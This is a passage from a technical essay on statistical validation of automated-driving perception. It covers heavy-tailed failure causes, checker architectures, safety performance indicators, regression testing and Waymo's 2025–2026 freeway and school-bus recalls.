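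Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to drone recordings of German motorways, which a neural network had sorted into categories. To be 95 percent confident that no scenario type with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 was missing, they needed 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories and 29,986 with 128. They had about 14,000, so the recordings count as complete if the engineers ask for 64 categories but not if they ask for 128. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose between the two.

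Other features of the study limit what a manufacturer could claim from it. The researchers balanced the data to make lane keeping, changes to the left and changes to the right about equally common, so the frequencies do not match real traffic. The network also assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category and therefore cannot identify any scenario as new. Because its only inputs are the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds, it could not distinguish a polished tanker in low sun from any other vehicle moving the same way.

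*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes whether the scenarios describe everything relevant in the driving data from whether the data contain everything relevant in the operational design domain. A team can answer the first question by examining its recordings more closely, but it needs evidence from outside those recordings to answer the second.

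### The heavy tail argument

A team can have a good estimate of the total unseen risk and still not know how hard that risk will be to remove. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), his slides for a NASA workshop, Philip Koopman compares two systems that fail equally often but for different numbers of reasons. The version below uses rounder figures than his.

Two cars each fail dangerously once per 100,000 km. One has ten causes of failure, each occurring once per million km. The other has 10,000 causes, each occurring once per billion km. Each car's team drives it 10 million km, records about 100 failures, and fixes every cause it has seen. A cause with rate r goes unseen over a distance d with probability e^(−rd).

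| | Ten causes | 10,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures from each cause in 10 million km | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a given cause never appears | 0.005% | 99% |
| Risk left after the fixes | Almost none | 99% |
| Distance between failures afterwards | About 2 billion km | 101,000 km |

The second team has done the same work, fixed about 100 problems and gained almost nothing. Koopman calls a distribution with very many rare causes a heavy tail. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving the vehicle and fixing each failure. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies this to ISO 21448 and argues that a heavy tail might make it economically infeasible to find enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios.

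A mixture is probably more realistic. If ten common causes together account for half the risk and 10,000 rare ones for the other half, 10 million km of driving and fixing removes about half the total. The next 90 million km removes only another 2 or 3 percent of the original total. A team would see rapid early progress and might wrongly expect it to continue.

The example assumes that every fix works. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. A team dealing with ten causes of failure will soon notice a failed fix because the problem returns. With 10,000 causes, the cars would have to drive about a billion km on the road before the team found out, though it could stage the situation on a track instead.

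The example also assumes that each fix removes only one cause, which may be too pessimistic. Training on one polished tanker may help a detector recognise many other shiny vehicles. Suppose the 10,000 causes form 100 families of 100, and fixing any member fixes its whole family. The remaining risk after 10 million km is then 37 percent instead of 99 percent. The risk therefore depends on how much a network generalises from each correction, as well as on the number of causes.

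#### Which car is nearer the truth

There is little direct evidence on whether perception failures follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman's 2018 slide is titled "Heavy Tail Distribution (?)". *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the problem to the rarity of dangerous events in an environment with very many variables, but also notes that nobody had properly defined or analysed the long tail. The 95 percent figure from Pal and colleagues comes from wristband and hospital data, and refers to conditions with few recordings, not to failures.

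In his recent essay, Koopman no longer treats the heavy tail as an open question. He argues that unusual combinations of ordinary things are practically endless. For example, a car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian has a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding up a portable stop sign, the car must stay stopped. Koopman also reads the industry's reliance on remote human assistants as an admission that companies cannot train for everything. He may be right, but a company would also want assistants if a few common situations kept confusing its cars.

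The failures that become public mostly involve ordinary situations, such as low sun, floodwater, school buses and police officers directing traffic. Public records cannot settle whether a few common causes still dominate, because regulators look for patterns, and a cause that occurs only once is unlikely to lead to a recall.

A manufacturer could get much closer to an answer by applying the Good-Turing estimate to the failures in its own log. In 10 million km with unchanged software, the car with ten causes and the car with 10,000 causes each produce about 100 failures. In the first car, each cause appears around ten times, while in the second, about 99 of the failures have a cause that appears only once. Dividing 99 by 10 million km gives one failure per 101,000 km, which is the rate that would remain in the second car after the fixes. The team must count before it changes the software,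 since a fixed cause cannot repeat. It must also decide when two failures have the same cause, which is difficult for a network because its errors cannot be traced to a line of code.

### Limiting effects without knowing causes

Safety engineers have a serious reply to the heavy tail argument, which is that they do not need a list of causes. Poddey and colleagues start from a short list of unacceptable losses and derive constraints that keep the system away from them. ISO 21448 also begins with hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, and Betschinske and colleagues set a separate validation target for each such behaviour, whatever triggers it. The argument has three premises:

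1. A vehicle can cause harm in only a few ways, and engineers can list them.
2. For each of these, engineers can limit how often it happens or how much harm it does without knowing what triggers it.
3. Whatever enforces the limit keeps working when the learned perception fails.

If all three are true, an incomplete list of triggering conditions is acceptable.

#### A short list of hazardous behaviours

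A car can do little more than accelerate, brake and steer, so the list of its hazardous movements can be short. For an emergency brake, the four unsafe commands in the STPA example are nearly the whole list.

Someone has to recognise hazardous behaviour to count it, and this can require knowing the context. For example, whether a car should stay stopped can depend on who is holding a stop sign. Poddey and colleagues note that people's expectations of an automated car are partly implicit, so no specification can state them completely. Collisions are easy to recognise, but it is harder to recognise behaviour that is dangerous only in a context that nobody considered.

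#### Bounds that ignore the cause

A team can measure a car's failure rate without knowing the causes. If the car drives 30 million km without braking falsely, the zero-event formula bounds the combined rate of all causes, including those nobody has identified. The car with 10,000 causes would clearly fail this test, with about 300 failures. A team can therefore measure how safe a car is even when a heavy tail of causes prevents it from making the car safe through repairs. For the rarest and most severe harms, however, the required distance is too long to drive.

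Engineers can also limit the severity of a failure. A shuttle with a top speed of 15 km/h can stop in about 1.1 metres of hard braking, and it has at most 9 percent of the kinetic energy it would have at 50 km/h. These figures are the same whether its detector missed a pale car, a polished tanker or a child in a costume. The speed limit does not help someone lying under the vehicle, and on a motorway it would make the shuttle a hazard to everyone behind it.

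Restricting the operating domain can likewise exclude a whole class of potential victims at once. A fence along a track keeps out most pedestrians, whatever they are wearing and whatever the light, while a rule against driving in fog removes only one condition that the engineers already knew about. Restricting who or what can enter is therefore more useful against unknown triggering conditions than restricting the weather in which the system operates.

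#### Protection that relies on the same perception

The third premise is the weakest for learned perception. Koopman's slides describe a common design in which a complicated "doer" controls the vehicle and a simple "checker" stops it from leaving a safe region. Engineers develop only the checker to a high safety standard, so the doer can contain a neural network. This works well for a speed limit, because the checker needs only the wheel speed. It also works for a planner if the checker has the obstacles' correct positions. But if the checker gets its obstacle list from the same detector that missed the standing car, the list is empty and the checker allows the fatal path. The slides present this design as a solution for control and planning, but put question marks beside machine learning for perception.

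| Protection | What it has to know | Does it depend on learned perception? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed top speed | Wheel speed | No |
| Boundary on a map | The vehicle's position | Not if satellites or markers supply the position |
| No driving in fog | Visibility | Often, if a camera network judges the view |
| Checker on the planned path | Where the obstacles are | Yes, unless it has its own sensor |
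| Stop for any solid object in the path | Raw distance measurements | No, but the same spray or fog may affect both |
| Remote assistant | When the car needs help | Usually |

The most promising entry for a road vehicle is the check on raw distance measurements. Suppose a laser scanner with simple software can reliably detect anything solid in the lane up to 15 metres ahead. A car that needs half a second before it brakes hard can stop within that distance from 43 km/h. Up to this speed, it would not need a trained network to avoid a standing car, whatever the car looked like. In practice, detection would not be fully reliable, because the scanner would miss some black or mirror-like surfaces. The car would also brake for steam, and at 43 km/h it could not stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out five metres ahead. It would need a separate rule for floodwater, which can look like a flat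 road to the scanner or return no echo.

A driving system can fail even when its perception component reports high uncertainty. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) tested a driving system in simulation and found about one failure in 10,000 runs, or one per 1,250 miles. In one run, the sun blinded the camera and the perception component correctly reported great uncertainty about the position of the vehicle ahead, but the planner accelerated the car into that vehicle. The fault was in conventional control software, which engineers can repair more easily than a trained network.

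Remote assistants, like a driver who waits for a warning, depend on the car's perception, because a car that has missed a stopped vehicle will not request help with it. In his essay, Koopman names four conditions for remote assistance to work: the car must detect when it needs help, the assistant must understand the situation, there must be enough time and control to act, and the assistant must not make a serious mistake. He considers the first a huge technical challenge, because trained networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

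Poddey and colleagues propose monitors that check the engineers' assumptions instead of particular conditions. For example, engineers may assume that the detector always finds a stationary car before it is within stopping distance. The vehicle can record every object first detected closer than that, without knowing why the detection was late. This helps reveal failures with unlisted causes, but only if the detector eventually finds the object. Under the paper's classification, a deviation that neither the model nor a monitor covers comes to light only through an unacceptable loss.

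The argument is therefore strong for a slow shuttle on a fenced route. But at 130 km/h, a vehicle that starts braking hard after half a second takes about 100 metres to stop. A manufacturer would have to show that a protective channel with that range rarely fails together with the main one. Based on the earlier calculations on sensor fusion, this can take almost as much data as testing the whole system.

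### When past frequencies no longer hold

Every statistical method in this section assumes that the future resembles the sample. Suppose a new kind of delivery robot appears a year after the car's release and makes up 0.5 percent of encounters. The chance of meeting a type absent from the old record rises from 0.6 to about 1.1 percent, but the estimate from that record stays at 0.6 percent. The car may handle the robots well, but mileage recorded before they appeared can't show whether it does.

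The car changes too. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety specialists, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update and every change in the environment may invalidate previous experience. In slides from the same year, *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, he questions the usual definition of a safety case, which covers a system "in a given operating environment", because real environments change and nobody can define them completely. A small software update may leave most of the evidence intact, but the manufacturer has to show that it does, and for a retrained network this is hard to establish from the size of the change.

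Some changes affect a whole fleet at once. Koopman's essay gives the example of a power cut, after which many robotaxis may need remote help at the same moment. If 1,000 cars each need help for one minute a day at random times, fewer than one needs it at any moment on average, and a handful of assistants is enough. If a power cut makes 500 of them call at once, most would have to wait. Average demand over the year barely changes, so an estimate based on averages would not reveal the problem.

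Deliberate attacks add a further problem, because the attacker chooses the input. Koopman's 2018 slides reproduce images in which changes too small for a person to notice made a network stop recognising a bus. Random variation would almost never produce such a pattern, so a probability estimated from random tests would be close to zero. Once someone has computed the pattern, they can use it as often as they like, probably on every vehicle with the same software. A trigger that would occur by chance once in a billion kilometres could then occur every day at one junction.

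A low failure rate in ordinary traffic is not evidence that a system can resist attack. Limits on speed and energy still apply during an attack if the attacker cannot change them, because they do not depend on how often a particular image occurs. If the system also has a laser scanner with simple software, an attacker who fools the camera must defeat the scanner too.

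## Learning from failures after release

Once a car is in use, it meets conditions that its engineers never tested. In the low-sun example, the manufacturer first releases its software to a small group of cars, and one of them brakes late. The engineers learn of it from a log entry, a driver's complaint or a police report. They replay the recording and find that glare lowered the detector's score. They can then switch the function off in low sun, retrain the detector, or do both. They test the new version on the original failure and on situations that the old version handled well. They also correct the claim in the safety case that the detector finds standing cars in daylight, and release the new version to a small group first.

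A staged release limits the harm from a bad version, but it also slows discovery, so it is good at catching frequent failures but poor at catching rare ones. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and a new version fails once per million miles. If 5 percent of the cars have the new version, they will produce about one failure every five weeks, while the whole fleet would produce four a week.

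Waymo took its cars onto freeways in stages. The cars first drove there with a safety driver, and in 2024 Waymo began driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Public service on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area began in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that a Waymo engineering director said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Construction and police activity both later caused problems for Waymo's cars.

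### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires manufacturers to check their safety cases against what happens on the road. They do this with safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. Each SPI has a threshold, and crossing it puts the claim in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. A detector's average score is an SPI only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

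| What to count | Claim it checks | What a bad value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New triggering conditions per million km | The search before release found most of the risk | Many more conditions remain |
| Repeats of a condition after its fix | The remedy works | The fix failed or was too narrow |
| Near misses, such as a car first detected within stopping distance | Perception leaves enough time to brake | Crashes may follow |
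| Low-sun approaches per 1,000 km | The engineers weighted their test results correctly | The risk estimate is wrong, even if the detector is unchanged |

The alarm threshold for weekly counts has to allow for chance. Suppose the safety case permits one false braking per 100,000 km and the fleet drives a million km a week. A fleet at the limit will average ten false brakings a week but have 16 or more in about one week out of 20. With a threshold of 20, this fleet sets off a false alarm less than once in five years. If the true rate doubles, the count reaches 20 in about half of all weeks, so the team will usually notice within two or three weeks.

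Repeated failures need a much lower threshold. If the safety case claims that engineers have eliminated a failure, one repeat disproves the claim. The count of new conditions is more useful as a trend. If the count stays level while the team fixes every condition it finds, the fixes are removing little of the remaining risk, as expected from the heavy tail argument.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed how its cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and decided on 8 June to conduct a recall, according to its amended filing with NHTSA.

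Waymo changed the software to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help a car inside a zone. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips from 25 June, and had updated every affected car by 29 June.

Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo changed where its cars could drive to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that road crews had closed with cones. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that none of the eleven entries caused a collision or injury.

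California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped its freeway service in other states. Besides the construction zones, the department cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, which appears to cover its whole driverless fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo still had no final remedy at the end of the month.

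In ISO 21448 terms, closed freeway lanes had been a known hazardous scenario since April. But that term covers several conditions that look very different to a car, including a sign on a ramp, a row of cones beside the lane and a line of police cars. If a team records all of them as "closed lanes", it will count the autumn entries as repeats and conclude that its remedy failed, but if it records them separately, it may count some as new conditions and conclude that its search was incomplete. Either conclusion could be right, and either is a reason to revisit the safety case.

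The change of 6 November also shows the limits of restricting the domain. A company can keep its cars away from a closure only if it knows about the closure, and road crews sometimes move cones without telling anyone. Keeping cars off all freeways is more reliable because it only requires identifying which road a car is on.

#### How long it takes to prove a remedy

The thirteen entries in April and May happened on only three of 38 days, or about one day in 13. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so it is safer to count days than cars. If the June remedy had changed nothing, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of 39 days without an entry. To show that days with entries had become ten times rarer, Waymo would need about 390 days without an entry.

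Waymo's cars returned to freeways 98 days before the first of the October entries. Even if no car entered a closed lane in that time, Waymo could only conclude, at 95 percent confidence, that entries now happened on no more than about one day in 33. Waymo could gather evidence faster by staging closures on a test track or by sending cars with safety drivers to real ones, which it says it will continue to do. It would then have to argue that these closures resemble those its customers will encounter.

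Official follow-up to a recall does not provide this proof. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) requires eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly record how many vehicles have received the remedy. That makes sense when owners have to take their cars to a dealer, but Waymo had finished updating its cars before the first report was due.

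### School buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA attributes this to a new method of predicting what other road users will do, in a release dated 20 August, and its interaction with an existing feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car drove off.

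The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, so the smaller stage of the release had not revealed the problem. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses and found the cause. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule, and decided on a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

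KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. But cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, continued to record violations, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). By late January the school district had counted 23 since the start of the school year.

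In one of them, on 12 January, the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November correction could not have prevented this, because it addressed a different cause of the same behaviour: how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying put.

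On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the reported incidents came after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* gives the number of vehicles as 2,895. The problem continued after the remedy, but the timing alone doesn't show that the remedy had no effect. About a year has passed since the remedy, compared with about three months between the August release and the end of the installation, so most incidents could fall after it even if they had become rarer.

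Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. It had earlier received 12 in about seven weeks, so this is fairly good evidence of improvement, even allowing for the summer holidays. That conclusion assumes that monitoring by police and bus cameras was as thorough as before, and incidents can happen without a citation.

Waymo can test a school bus remedy much faster than a freeway remedy, because its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week. At 3,000 encounters a week, ten weeks without a failure would show that fewer than about one encounter in 10,000 goes wrong, if the encounters are independent and Waymo notices every failure.

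### A good average and a recurring failure

Waymo's main reply to criticism is its crash record. Its latest comparison covers 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed.

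The first figure implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which is a large improvement even at the lower end. Waymo made the calculation itself and adjusted the human crash rate upward to account for injury crashes that human drivers do not report.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found a similar advantage in 50 million earlier miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

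These figures are compatible with the recalls because driving into a closed lane or past a school bus usually doesn't cause a crash, so crash counts usually leave it out. If each of the 24 freeway entries had carried a 1 percent chance of a serious crash, the expected total would rise by about a quarter of a crash, and the reduction would fall from 95 percent to a little over 94 percent. Even so, a car entering a work zone at freeway speed is a serious danger to the people repairing the road.

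Waymo's comparison could not have detected the freeway problem because it excludes freeways, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. The article also reports that the miles go back to 2019, so the average combines many software versions, most of them no longer in use.

A good average safety record is a strong argument for letting the cars operate, since keeping them off the road would put more people in cars that crash more often. But the company can keep that benefit and still fix or restrict a particular failure, so the average is a weak argument for leaving the failure alone. Philip Koopman makes a related criticism in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations and play down edge cases.

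### How retraining brings back old errors

Retraining a detector to cope with low sun also changes how it handles night scenes and rain, because it uses the same weights for every image. If the new training set contains only low sun, the detector can quickly lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in the old images reduces the problem, but cars that the old detector only just recognised can still fall below the detection threshold.

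An update can improve a detector's average score and still introduce new failures. Suppose the old detector misses 100 of 10,000 test vehicles and the new one misses 80. The new detector may have fixed 50 of the old misses and added 30 new ones. If the 50 were all cars and the 30 are all motorcycles at night, the update has made the car more dangerous for motorcyclists.

Teams usually use regression testing to catch old failures that come back. They keep every situation that once caused a failure, and important ones the car handled well, and run each new version on all of them. They compare the results case by case and block the release if a serious old failure has returned. Some changes are harmless, such as failing to detect another car 150 metres away in one image, so someone has to decide in advance which changes matter.

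The collection also loses value as evidence if the team trains on it. A detector trained on the recording of the low-sun crash will probably pass a test on that recording, but it may still fail on the next white car in the glare. Engineers therefore need to keep some examples of each old failure out of the training data.

Regression tests can miss failures caused by interactions between two parts of the software. In Waymo's August 2025 release, the new prediction method may well have scored better than the old one when tested alone. A stored test with a school bus would have caught the problem only if it ran long enough for the software to classify the waiting car as an obstruction.

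### What earlier test evidence is still worth

Parts of the safety case remain valid after an update. Braking distances and the frequency of low sun stay the same when engineers retrain the detector. Engineers can also run the new detector on old recordings from the same cameras, as long as they kept the raw images and did not train on them.

Evidence from long distances without a crash is harder to carry over. For an old version A and a new version B,

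failure rate of B ≤ failure rate of A + rate of cases in which B fails and A does not

Suppose version A has driven 30 million km without an event, which supports an upper limit of one event per 10 million km. To show that version B adds no more than another one per 10 million km, the team again needs about 30 million km without a case in which only B fails. The two limits then add up to one event per 5 million km. A's distance therefore doesn't reduce the distance B must drive, unless the team has other reasons to trust B.

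A large fleet can at least cover the distance safely in shadow mode, where version A drives while B processes the same sensor data without controlling the car. The car records where they disagree. Waymo added about 50 million miles to its record in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a fleet would cover 30 million km in about five weeks, if the cars had enough computing power to run both versions. As with replayed recordings, B's decisions do not affect what the sensors record, so shadow mode tests a detector better than a planner.

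### Misses that leave no record

Comparing two versions of a detector in shadow mode cannot reveal a car that both miss, and field data in general can leave out missed detections in the same way. If a detector misses a pedestrian on the kerb and the pedestrian stays there, the car drives on and the log looks the same as for an empty street. A worse detector can even produce a log with fewer events if the log relies on the detector to recognise them.

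Official crash data have a similar gap because the federal reporting order for automated vehicles covers only crashes, which it defines as any physical contact with a vehicle, person or property. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper article, reports that the federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, but Waymo's recall filing describes six cars driving into construction zones there in April.

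Outside observers can help a company check its own monitoring. The bus cameras in Austin work independently of Waymo's software, so Waymo could compare their records with its own. If the cameras recorded 20 violations and Waymo's monitoring had found 15 of them, the monitoring would be catching about 75 percent. Comparing the lists of two hazard analysis teams relies on the same reasoning, but the cameras and Waymo's software are much less likely to share a blind spot than two teams are. The method is limited because few other hazards are recorded by independent cameras.

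A manufacturer can save short recordings at random times, whether or not anything seemed to happen, and have people label them. If the detector misses one object in 1,000, labelling 10,000 objects should reveal about ten misses. A miss that happens once in 10 million objects will almost never appear in a sample of that size.
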